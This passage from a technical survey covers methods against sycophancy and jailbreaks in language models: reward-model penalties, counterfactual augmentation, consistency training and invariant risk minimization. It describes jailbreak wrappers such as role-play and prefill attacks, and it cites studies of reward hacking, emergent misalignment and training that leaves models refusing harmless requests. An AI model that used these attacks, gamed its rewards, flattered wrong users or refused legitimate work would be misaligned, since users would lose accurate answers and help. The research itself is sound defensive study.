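A second theorem extends the comparison from invariant models to all models. Under the same conditions, if the association is purely spurious and every value of Z occurs with more than one label, the best invariant model has the lowest worst-case error of any model. This is because a model that uses a correlation to reduce its error in one population has higher error when the correlation reverses. In the experiments, the model trained without a penalty to predict helpfulness did worse than chance when the researchers reversed the correlation strongly enough.

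The second theorem fails if the shared part carries information about Y. In the counterexample, the text contains a certain feature only when Y and Z are both 1. The feature therefore guarantees that Y = 1 in every population, but an invariant model can't use it. A correct derivation in a user's message is similar, because it appears only if the user holds an opinion and the opinion is right.

In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) assume that associations are purely spurious and find three contexts in which a group criterion is equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

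| Source of bias | Example | Equivalent criterion | Most accurate in an unbiased population? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Police record a larger share of one group's crimes | Demographic parity | No general guarantee |
| Selection on the label | Data cover only patients who had lab tests, which depends on disease and social status | Equalized odds | Yes, if the share of each label stays the same |
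| Selection on the predictors | Data cover only one bank's customers, which depends on their finances and group | Calibration | Yes |

Preference data most resembles the first row, since a rater's choice is an imperfect record of which response is better and the user's opinion may bias it. This is also the row without a guarantee of accuracy, because the true labels are missing. In experiments with census data and a simulated protected attribute, the counterfactually fair model matched a model trained on unbiased data when the bias came from selection. Under measurement error, it reached 82.0 percent accuracy, compared with 80.3 percent for an ordinary model and 86.7 percent for one trained on true labels. The fair model therefore recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to measurement error.

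These equivalences assume faithfulness, meaning that no causal effects cancel exactly. The model that reverses every decision violates this assumption because its effects on different people cancel. Faithfulness is plausible for causes nobody designed, but less so for a model trained with a penalty, because training can also reduce the penalty by finding effects that cancel.

### The dispute over demographic parity

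*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues for a much broader equivalence. If it held, a developer could ignore causal graphs and compare averages instead.

If people's background variables are independent of the protected attribute, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. Changing the attribute would leave each person's distribution of predictions the same, so the groups must have the same overall distribution. The converse argument starts with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and defines its output to be the background variable. A second predictor that reports this variable is then counterfactually fair.

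Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, accepts the first direction for simple graphs but rejects the second. Silva, a co-author of the original paper on counterfactual fairness, gives the example of a predictor that standardizes a score within each group:

Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A.

If a predictor standardizes scores within each group, both groups have the same distribution of predictions. Someone two standard deviations above their group's mean gets a prediction of 2. The prediction they would have gotten in the other group depends on ρ, the correlation between a person's actual score and the score they would have had in that group. If the scores are normally distributed, this counterfactual prediction averages 2ρ, which is 2 if ρ = 1 but only 1 if ρ = 0.5. The predictor is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1, and we can't estimate ρ from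 data because we never observe the same person's score in both groups.

Silva has the better argument, because a background variable is part of a claim about how the world works, and an analyst can't define it to be whatever makes a predictor fair. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they build a causal model of their own choice, and that demographic parity need not imply counterfactual fairness when someone else has specified the model. Their second result is therefore much weaker than their title suggests.

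For a reward model, a tester can measure the equivalent of ρ by scoring the same response under both prompts. The tester still cannot observe how the human rater would have chosen.

### Signatures in reward models

A developer could create the missing pairs by rewriting answers, as *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) does, but a signature lets them use the data as it is. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the marginal penalty to reward models. In its causal graph, the prompt and response influence the rater's choice, and an unwanted factor Z, such as the response's length, also influences it directly. The method sorts responses into bins by Z and penalizes differences between the bins' score distributions. A conditional version does this separately for chosen and rejected responses.

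To test the method on sycophancy, they trained Llama 3 8B on questions in which the user tentatively suggests an answer. In 80 percent of the training pairs, they added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response, and in the other 20 percent they added it to the rejected one. After reinforcement learning, they sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.67 percent of the prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.64 percent with the marginal penalty and 19.78 percent with the conditional penalty.

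The conditional penalty suits the way this data was built. Suppose that, on merit alone, every chosen response deserves a score of 1 and every rejected response −1. Responses with the phrase, 80 percent of which were chosen, then average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and those without it average −0.6. A reward model that ignores the phrase therefore fails the marginal test but passes the conditional one. But the conditional penalty doesn't always do better. The marginal penalty reduced demographic discrimination more, and on film reviews the conditional penalty lowered average accuracy from about 74 percent to about 60 percent.

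A bigger limitation is that the user's suggestion in these prompts is always correct, so "Yes, you are right" is true. The experiment shows that a penalty can weaken a verbal habit, but it doesn't test whether the model would agree with a user who is wrong. The model also couldn't learn from this data to prefer the correct answer over the user's, because the two are always the same. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that when two features of the responses are perfectly correlated, no analysis of the choices can separate their effects.

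Defining Z as the user's opinion doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a reward model gives "China" a score of 2 and "India" a score of 0 when the user has no opinion, and reverses the scores when the user suggests India. If both answers are equally common, the scores have the same distribution with and without the opinion. The marginal penalty is therefore zero, even though the reward model always favors the answer the user suggests.

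If Z is instead whether the response agrees with the user, the marginal penalty detects this reward model, but it also penalizes an honest one. When users are usually right, responses that agree with them deserve higher scores on average. The conditional penalty avoids this problem as long as raters choose the true answer. If raters always choose the agreeable answer, all the chosen responses agree with the user and all the rejected ones disagree, so neither group contains both kinds of response for the penalty to compare.

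*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to avoid choosing Z. It splits the reward model's internal representation of a prompt and response into two parts, and only the first part determines the score. A second predictor uses the other part to predict the rater's choice, while training adjusts the representation to make these predictions fail. Further terms in the training objective limit how much information the first part holds and require the two parts together to preserve the original representation.

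They trained reward models on data in which "Sure, here is the response:" preceded 80 percent of chosen responses and 20 percent of rejected ones. On test pairs with the phrase added at random, an ordinary reward model's accuracy was 11.4 percentage points lower than that of the same kind of model trained and tested without the phrase. The factored model's accuracy was only 1.7 points lower. This is a good result for an irrelevant phrase, but the phrase expresses willingness to help, not agreement with a belief. The method also can't identify a feature as unwanted if the feature reliably predicts what raters choose. If raters like agreement, training favors including it in the part of the model that determines the score.

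### When raters prefer agreement

Agreement with the user can predict a rater's choice either because raters like agreement itself or because they care only about truth and users are often right. In the second case, a reward model that simply favors agreement predicts raters' choices with 80 percent accuracy if users are right 80 percent of the time, but with only 30 percent accuracy in a population where users are right 30 percent of the time.

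Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, model how the second kind of preference spreads from raters to the assistant. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the preference training described earlier.) In their idealized version, training multiplies the probability of each response y by a factor that grows with its reward r:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)),

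where x is the prompt, π₀ is the model before this training and β is the strength of the training. For prompts that express a false belief, let p be the probability that the original model agrees. Let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(βr) over agreeing and correcting responses, and let M be its average over all responses. The probability of agreement then changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / M.

For example, suppose the model originally agrees with a false belief 20 percent of the time (p = 0.2), and agreeing responses score 1 while correcting responses score 0. Agreement rises to about 40 percent at β = 1 and 65 percent at β = 2. If the scores are reversed, it falls to about 8 percent at β = 1. If p were zero, agreement would stay at zero.

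The scores come from raters' comparisons. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the standard model of preferences fits the raters, agreeing responses get higher average scores exactly when the average log-odds of a rater choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one is positive. Agreement can therefore get a lower average score even when raters choose it most of the time, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. For example, if raters choose agreement with probability 60 percent in nine comparisons out of ten and 1 percent in the tenth, they choose it 54 percent of the time overall, but the average log-odds is −0.09, so agreement gets a slightly lower average score.

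The researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts in which the user was wrong. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Sampling more responses and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

If raters like agreement itself, the purely spurious condition fails. Whether a response agrees depends on the user's opinion, and agreement influences the rater's choice, so agreement belongs to the shared part of the input. If there is no selection, the marginal signature still holds for every invariant model, so a developer can use it as a check. But an invariant model is no longer guaranteed to have the lowest worst-case error. If raters in every population like agreement, a developer who requires invariance is deliberately overruling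 them, and the resulting reward model will predict their choices less well than one that takes agreement into account.

The developer has good reason to overrule the raters, because agreement with the user may influence their choices without making the answer any better. But because this is measurement error, an invariant reward model isn't guaranteed to be more accurate. To check whether it is, the developer needs evidence about correctness from outside the preference data.

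Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that also needs such evidence. On prompts that express a false belief, it subtracts

λ = max(0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀))

from the reward of every agreeing response. In the example with β = 1, λ is 1, and agreement stays at 20 percent. They prove that this is the smallest change to the trained model that keeps sycophancy from rising above its original level. They have not tested the correction, and it requires knowing which beliefs are false and reliably detecting agreement.

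Raters seem to like agreement more in some datasets than in others. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly each response validated the user's claim. They took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more validating and subtracted the share in which it was less validating. The table gives the differences in percentage points for three human preference datasets.

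| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters who care only about truth could have produced the row for valid factual claims. The last row is harder to explain that way, at least for Chatbot Arena, where raters preferred validation most strongly when the user was wrong. These comparisons suggest that no single causal graph fits all preference data, but they don't prove that agreement caused the choices, because validating responses may also have been warmer or better written.

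Differences among raters may explain part of the variation. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open platform, whereas Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that when people rate responses to their own prompts, the same traits can influence both the prompt and the rating. For example, medical experts ask more specialized questions and prefer more technical answers. People who state firm opinions might likewise enjoy agreement the most, which would make their choices a poor guide to what other users want.

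Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when people rate responses to their own prompts, partly because raters who share a user's misconception will prefer the response that repeats it. Comparing the three datasets can't show whether this is true, because they also differ in their questions, instructions and responses. A direct test would use one set of prompts and responses, and choose at random whether the prompt's writer or an independent rater rates the responses.

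## Counterfactual data augmentation and consistency training

A developer who can write both halves of a counterfactual pair can train on the pair directly, without needing a statistical signature. Fairness researchers tried this on text classifiers in 2018 and had trouble with asymmetric counterfactuals, where the edit should change the output.

### Swapping identity words

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) studies programs that flag toxic comments, defined as those rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. An ordinary classifier trained on Wikipedia comments gave "Some people are gay" a 98 percent probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2 percent probability. Words such as "gay" are relatively common in toxic comments, so the classifier had learned to treat the word itself as a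 sign of toxicity.

They made counterfactual pairs by replacing one identity word with another, and compared three remedies:

- Blindness replaces every identity word with the same placeholder.
- Counterfactual augmentation adds the edited comments to the training data, each with the label of the original comment.
- Counterfactual logit pairing adds a penalty for giving the two halves of a pair different scores.

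With logit pairing, training minimizes

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|,

where J is the ordinary prediction error, y is the label, g(x) is the log-odds that the classifier assigns to toxicity, x′ is a randomly edited version of x, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Probabilities of 98 and 2 percent correspond to log-odds of about 3.9 and −3.9, so the pair above would add 7.8λ. The penalty doesn't use the label y, so it could also apply to text that nobody has labeled.

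The table shows the average gap in predicted probability between the two members of a pair. Garg and colleagues trained with 35 identity words from a list of 50 and held out the rest for testing.

| Method | Nontoxic comments | Toxic comments | Nontoxic comments, held-out words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.087 |
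| Logit pairing (λ = 5) | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 |
| Logit pairing on nontoxic comments only (λ = 1) | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.095 |

Augmentation helped little on nontoxic comments, probably because it only gives the classifier more examples and never compares its outputs for the original and altered comments. Logit pairing almost eliminated the gap without making the classifier worse overall at ranking toxic comments above nontoxic ones. But the improvement mostly applied to the words used in training. On held-out words, even the strongest pairing only reduced the gap from 0.091 to 0.076. Similarly, a language model trained to ignore "I think the answer is B" might still change its answer when asked "Are you sure?"

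Some toxic comments should not get the same score as their counterfactuals. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so this pair is an asymmetric counterfactual. Garg and colleagues expected such pairs to be rarer among nontoxic comments, so they tried applying the penalty to nontoxic comments only. This should have let the classifier score the two halves of a toxic pair differently.

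This didn't work, because the gap on toxic comments also fell to almost nothing (last row of the table). The classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, and training had made the lists for different identity words nearly the same, so it could barely tell those words apart in toxic comments either. (With λ = 5, the lists' average similarity rose from 0.25 to 0.81, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction.) When the researchers applied the penalty to all comments, the classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary one had caught, 27 of which had asymmetric counterfactuals. It caught 20 that the ordinary one had missed, none of which had asymmetric counterfactuals.

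Even if the training pairs are chosen carefully, the model may also become invariant on other kinds of pairs. For example, a language model that learns to ignore users' bare opinions may also learn to ignore their evidence. Ma and colleagues measured this loss of updating in response to evidence.

### Two kinds of pair for a reward model

One way to prevent this is to include asymmetric pairs in the training data with their correct labels. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* does so for reward models. It assumes that a response has causal attributes, such as factual accuracy and relevance, which determine its quality, and spurious attributes, such as length and formatting, which only correlate with raters' choices. A language model lists the causal attributes and then helps to produce two kinds of pair:

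- In a causal pair, the language model rewrites a response to make one causal attribute better or worse, while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
- In a neutral pair, two existing responses appear under an unrelated question. Neither response answers it, so the reward model learns to treat them as tied, with a probability of 0.5 that either is better.

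For example, suppose the data contains a long, clear answer and a short, muddled one to a question about photosynthesis. Both are useless when paired with a question about tax law. If the reward model still prefers the long one, it is probably rewarding length or style, and labeling the new pair a tie discourages this. Unlike the penalties on a chosen factor Z described earlier, this method doesn't require the developer to identify length as the problem. The method keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or predicts with low confidence.

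On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the method improved average accuracy by up to 5.4 percent, with gains of up to 13.2 percent on safety and 7.2 percent on reasoning.

It is less clear how much neutral pairs can reduce sycophancy. Length is a property of the response alone, but agreement depends on both the response and what the user said. A response that endorses the user's view of rice production no longer agrees with the user when it is paired with a question about tax law. Training on neutral pairs can therefore stop a reward model from rewarding phrases such as "You're absolutely right", but it cannot make the model's scores independent of agreement itself.

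A causal pair could do more. If a user's prompt says India grows the most rice, the language model could rewrite a correct answer to name India, and the developer would label the original as better. But this works only if the language model can identify the right answer, so the information about correctness again has to come from outside the preference data.

### Training the clean answer onto the wrapped prompt

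Consistency training needs no labels for its targets, because they come from the model being trained. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), a method introduced by Chua and colleagues, the developer starts with a clean prompt, such as "What is 2 + 2? (A): 5, (B): 4." The wrapped prompt adds "I like answer A, but what do you think?" The model answers the clean prompt, and the developer then fine-tunes it to give the same answer to the wrapped one. The loss for each pair is

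−Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | y₍<t₎, wrapped prompt), with y sampled from π₀(· | clean prompt),

where π₀ is the model before this training, π_θ is the model during it, and yₜ is word t of the answer. Averaged over many sampled answers, the loss is smallest when the model's response distribution on the wrapped prompt equals its original distribution on the clean one. If the model originally chooses B with probability 0.9 on the clean prompt and 0.6 on the wrapped one, training therefore aims for 0.9, not 1.

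Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that using the model's own answers avoids two kinds of staleness. A fixed set of example answers may follow guidelines the developer has since changed, or come from a weaker model. When they fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5, its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell from 90.3 to 66.4 percent, compared with 89.1 percent after BCT. Answers from a model only one generation older lowered accuracy much less.

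They also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which compares the model's internal states. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it has a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). ACT minimizes

E over t and l of ‖h_θ,t,l(wrapped) − h₀,t,l(clean)‖²,

where h_θ,t,l is the current model's activation at token t and layer l, and h₀,t,l is the original model's. The clean activations stay fixed as targets, so training changes only how the model processes the wrapped prompt. The average covers only the tokens at the end of the two prompts that are identical in both. Matching all token positions made training unstable.

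Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would help. While Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, processed a wrapped prompt, they overwrote its activations at every layer with those from the clean prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86 percent of the time, up from 49 percent. Overwriting a single middle layer raised the rate to 65 percent. Training with ACT raised it to 64 percent, about two fifths of the improvement from overwriting every layer.

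### Fewer jailbreaks, more refusals

Irpan and colleagues tested the methods on sycophancy and on jailbreaks, which are wordings or added text designed to make a model grant a request it would otherwise refuse. A jailbreak might ask the model to play an amoral character who never says no. On ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, BCT reduced the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8 to 2.9 percent.

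The table shows averages over two jailbreak tests and two tests of harmless requests that look harmful. The last column is for versions of the model trained separately on sycophancy data. DPO used the clean answer as the preferred response and the wrapped answer as the rejected one.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered | Avoided the user's wrong suggestion |
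|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.5% | 93.8% | 86.0% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% | 89.2% |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| DPO | 5.8% | 73.8% | 73.0% |

BCT prevented most jailbreaks, but the model also stopped answering nearly a fifth of the harmless requests. ACT prevented fewer jailbreaks and caused fewer of these refusals. The harmless requests were designed to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals than the table suggests. The tests included only 191 harmless requests, and the 95 percent confidence interval for BCT's 75.5 percent runs from 66.5 to 83.8.

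The choice of training examples probably explains much of the over-refusal. Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the clean request and granted the wrapped one. This ensured that the targets were safe, but they were also all refusals. A model that refused everything, or everything with a role-play in it, would fit such data well. Refusal stability also requires the model to keep granting harmless requests when they are wrapped, so the training data should include harmless requests in the same wrappers, with helpful answers as targets. Irpan and colleagues left such examples out to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding them would reduce over-refusal.

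Sycophancy fell slightly in Gemini, which already resisted most suggestions. It fell more in the open Gemma 3 27B, whose rate of avoiding the suggested answer rose from 68 percent to about 80 percent with either method.

However, the user's suggestion in this data is always wrong. A model could learn to reject whatever option the user names, and this would also fit most of the training data, because the model's clean answer is usually correct. The test doesn't distinguish such a contrarian model from one that ignores the suggestion. Including correct suggestions in both training and testing would do so, because the contrarian model would then get easy questions wrong. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that the model may learn to ignore too much of the prompt.

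### Learning from its own responses

BCT trains the model on complete answers that it wrote without the cue, so each word it learns to predict follows earlier words that were already good. In use, the model has to continue from its own words. If it has begun to argue for the user's suggestion, the training never covered how to continue from there.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, therefore let the model respond to the wrapped prompt during training. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the same response after the clean prompt and scores each word of it. The training signal for word t is

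δₜ = log π_θ(yₜ | y₍<t₎, wrapped prompt) − log π₀(yₜ | y₍<t₎, clean prompt),

and training reduces its average. For example, suppose the model begins its response with answer C, to which it gives a probability of 0.6 after "THE ANSWER IS C", while the frozen copy gives C a probability of 0.1 without that sentence. Then δ = log 6 ≈ 1.8, and training makes C less likely. If the response has already argued for C at length, the frozen copy will probably expect C too, so most of the penalty falls on the words that started the argument.

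One comparison of on-policy training with BCT used three open models, 14,222 training pairs and 6,000 test pairs. On average, the models adopted the user's wrong answer on 15.4 percent of questions before training, 11.2 percent after BCT and 8.1 percent after on-policy training. The models sometimes chose the same wrong answer even when the prompt didn't suggest it. With that rate subtracted, the remaining effect after on-policy training was 1 to 3 percentage points, about half of the effect remaining after BCT.

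On-policy training also did less damage to other abilities than BCT. After BCT on sycophancy data, gpt-oss-20b lost between 15 and 35 points on three tests of science, mathematics and instruction following, whereas on-policy training kept it within about 7 points of its original scores. After BCT on jailbreak data, the same model scored below 10 percent on all three. On-policy training takes more computation, because the model writes new responses throughout training and the frozen copy scores them.

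Both methods stopped nearly all of a fixed set of jailbreaks. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. Two Qwen models resisted these attackers better after on-policy training than after BCT. gpt-oss-20b resisted them about equally well after either method, but BCT made it refuse far more harmless requests.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to decide which pairs should get the same response. The clean prompt asks for a script for a phishing scam that tricks people into giving away personal information. The wrapped prompt asks for a film scene in which a scammer contacts a potential victim and tries to trick them. The BCT model wrote a scene, while the on-policy model refused, and the paper presents the refusal as the success. But films often include such scenes, so a screenwriter could have a good reason to ask for one. If the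 scene would be no more useful to a scammer than an ordinary crime drama, the pair is an asymmetric counterfactual, and the training has taught the model to refuse a legitimate request.

### Other internal targets and other threats

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah et al., 2026) tests two methods that match other parts of the model's computation between the clean and wrapped prompts. One matches the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens. The other matches the activations of the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately after the attention step in each layer.

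Attention matching and feed-forward matching both reduced sycophancy more than BCT did, on average over five open models. Attention matching left about 2 percent of the original effect of the user's suggestion, and feed-forward matching left about 19 percent. These two methods and ACT changed the model's activations in similar directions, while BCT changed them in a different direction. Irpan and colleagues had already found that BCT moves the activations for the clean and wrapped prompts further apart, even as it makes the outputs more alike. A model's outputs can therefore become invariant without the model processing the two prompts in the same way.

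Matching internal states works only if the cue comes before some text that the two prompts share. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's response, such as "Sure, here's a tutorial". A language model processes text from left to right, so these words can't affect the activations for the prompt before them. Those activations already match, so the internal methods have nothing to correct. BCT eliminated the effect of prefill attacks because it trains the model on the words that follow the attacker's.

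Gautam and colleagues also tested whether training against one threat affects others. The table gives results for Gemma 3 27B, and lower numbers are better. The sycophancy column shows the effect of the user's suggestion relative to the untrained model. The frustration column gives a score from 0 to 10 for how distressed the model's responses sound when a user repeatedly rejects its answers. The prefill column shows how much more often the model complies with harmful requests because of the attack.

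| Training | Sycophancy | Jailbreak success | Frustration | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Feed-forward matching on sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| BCT on jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| BCT on frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training against jailbreaks more than halved the effect of users' suggestions, although the training data contained no examples of sycophancy. Training against frustration, however, made jailbreaks much more successful. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is right when a user keeps rejecting its answers but not when a user keeps pushing for something dangerous.

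In the third row, training on jailbreaks left jailbreak success at 0.51, compared with 0.49 before, whereas Irpan and colleagues reduced it from 76.4 to 11.0 percent on the same model and the same set of harmful requests. The different starting rates suggest that the two studies used different jailbreaks, and the studies also fine-tuned the model differently. Until someone isolates the cause of the difference in results, Irpan and colleagues' large reductions are evidence only of what BCT can do under one training setup.

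### When the clean answer is bad

All these methods copy the model's behavior on one prompt to another. Suppose a model behaves badly on 10 percent of clean prompts and 40 percent of wrapped ones. Perfect BCT would reduce the rate on wrapped prompts to 10 percent. But if the model behaved badly on 80 percent of clean prompts, perfect BCT would raise the rate on wrapped prompts to 80 percent.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied models that had a flaw from the start. They fine-tuned open models to have one of four flaws:

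- Reward hacking means exploiting weaknesses in how a task is graded instead of doing the task.
- Emergent misalignment means broadly harmful behavior that develops after training on a narrow set of bad examples, here risky financial advice.
- A spurious correlation is a misleading shortcut, here the assumption that a restaurant review is positive if it mentions ambiance.
- Sycophancy here means confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

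The sycophantic models were created using about 20 examples in which a user correctly gives the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. The models then confirmed wrong answers 78 percent of the time on average.

They then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. In the other five, the model generates its own new training answers. In four of these, it either samples three responses and keeps the one to which it assigns the highest probability, keeps only answers that agree across different formats, revises a first draft, or grades its own responses. The fifth generates responses in several ways and uses a separate ranking model to select among them.

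For each flaw, the table shows how many runs across all seven methods reduced it, then the average percentage-point change in its rate for BCT, ACT and a control.

| Flaw | Runs that improved | BCT | ACT | Greedy self-training (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% of 175 | −48.5 | −55.2 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% of 160 | −17.5 | −17.2 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% of 173 | −13.2 | +9.5 | +1.2 |
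| Sycophancy | 25% of 174 | +10.0 | +18.8 | −0.7 |

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking, but it reduced sycophancy in only 43 of 174 runs. Africa and Mani suggest that the training removes behavior that varies from one response to the next and reinforces behavior that is stable. The sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward hacks took many forms. The effect on reward hacking may depend on model size, however. In ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose every time, by 23 points on average.

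### Selection or self-training

Africa and Mani study methods that generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that a response with score s is misaligned. They prove that if η never decreases as the score rises, selection makes misaligned responses at least as common as before, and adding more candidates never makes them less common. If η never increases, the reverse holds. Both results follow because the highest of several scores tends to be higher than a single score, so selection favors the traits of high-scoring responses.

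For example, suppose half of a model's responses score high, and 60 percent of those are sycophantic, compared with 20 percent of the rest. A single response is sycophantic 40 percent of the time. With two candidates, at least one scores high 75 percent of the time, so the selected response is sycophantic with probability 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.50. With four candidates, the probability rises to 57.5 percent.

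A developer can estimate η before training, so the result is useful as a warning. But the result doesn't explain most of what happened in the experiments. The measured curves were mostly flat, with misalignment varying by less than 10 percentage points between low and high scores. In a test on reward hacking, choosing among multiple candidates worked no better overall than using a single response.

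Greedy self-training, the control in the last column of the table, trains the model on its own single most probable response to each prompt, with no scoring, selection or revision. This reduced reward hacking in 70 percent of runs, so much of the improvement from the answer-generating methods may come from training on self-generated text of any kind. The control left sycophancy almost unchanged, while four of the five answer-generating methods raised it by 4 to 8 points on average.

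Africa and Mani attribute the increase in sycophancy to selecting or revising responses, but the evidence is fairly weak. In matched runs, only the method that checks agreement across formats increased sycophancy significantly more than the control did (p = 0.042). The control also used the most probable response, while most of the other methods sampled more randomly. And if scores barely predict sycophancy, it is unclear why selecting by score should increase it. Revision is a more plausible cause because it changes the responses themselves, and the weak link between scores and sycophancy applies only to selection.

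### Reconciling the two sets of results

The increase in sycophancy occurred mainly in models without preference training. Africa and Mani compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a base model and a finished assistant, after giving both the same flaw. The answer-generating methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base model and lowered it by 0.2 points in the assistant. Consistency training is therefore less of a concern for a finished assistant than the overall average suggests, but more of a concern when applied earlier in training.

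Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with Irpan and colleagues' results to the quality of the clean answers. Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary assistants, whose clean answers were usually good, and discarded jailbreak pairs in which the model hadn't refused the clean request. The models that had deliberately been made sycophantic often gave bad answers even to clean prompts, so training with BCT and ACT reproduced the flaw.

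This is probably right, but the way Africa and Mani built their pairs may also have contributed. In their example, the clean prompt is a request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. The wrapped prompt contains the statement "I think GCD(56, 21) = 14", a reason for it and the question "Is this right?" The clean prompt contains no opinion to agree with, so it isn't obvious what a sycophantic answer to it would look like, unless the model had learned to offer praise and confirmation regardless of the question. The two prompts also contain different questions and share almost no wording at the end, where ACT compares activations. They are not strictly a counterfactual pair, because they differ in more than the opinion.

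Damage to the models could also explain the increase in sycophancy. One table in the paper gives an average MMLU score of 26 percent after BCT, and guessing would give 25 percent. The paper's capability tables contradict one another, so this figure may be wrong. If it is right, some of these models may have confirmed wrong answers because they could no longer do the arithmetic. For BCT, the increase could also be due to chance, since 7 of its 20 runs improved. The result for ACT is much less likely to be chance, since only 2 of its 20 runs improved.

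A consistency target is only as good as the clean answer it copies. For refusals, a developer can check the targets fairly easily by confirming that the model refused the harmful request. For factual questions, the developer needs to know the right answer, so checking the targets requires labels. Irpan and colleagues say that, unlike earlier work, their method also enforces consistency on questions the model gets wrong. Before training, Gemma 2 2B answered 39 percent of MMLU questions incorrectly with no suggestion from a user. On questions like these, BCT trains the model to repeat its own mistake whatever the user says. This does no harm when the user's suggestion is also wrong, as it always was in their data, but in real conversations the user is sometimes right.

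## Invariant risk minimization and its variants

Consistency training and independence penalties both require the developer to know in advance which factor should not matter. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is designed to infer this from the data. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduce it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* with the example of classifying photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so a classifier can do well in training by relying on the background, and then fail on a cow on a beach. But suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80 percent of the cows stand on grass in one and 90 percent in the other. Cows have the same shape in both countries but appear on grass at different rates, and IRM uses this difference to identify the background as something the classifier should ignore.

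### One classifier for every environment

Each source of data is an environment. Misleading correlations differ between environments, while the true relation stays the same. The model has two parts: a representation, Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier, w, which turns the features into a prediction. With Rᵉ for the average error in environment e, IRM solves

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

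subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower error than w.

This is a two-level problem because the constraint contains a separate minimization for each environment. For the usual measures of error, the constraint means that the average label for inputs with the same features is the same in every environment.

For example, suppose X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. Let Y = X₁ + noise and X₂ = Y + noise. X₁ and the first noise term each have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the second noise term always has variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from both variables is 0.09X₁ + 0.91X₂ in the first environment and 0.05X₁ + 0.95X₂ in the second. The best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ in both environments, so a representation that keeps only X₁ satisfies the constraint. It predicts less accurately in training, but its accuracy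 doesn't change if someone sets X₂ to a million.

### The gradient penalty and the colored digits

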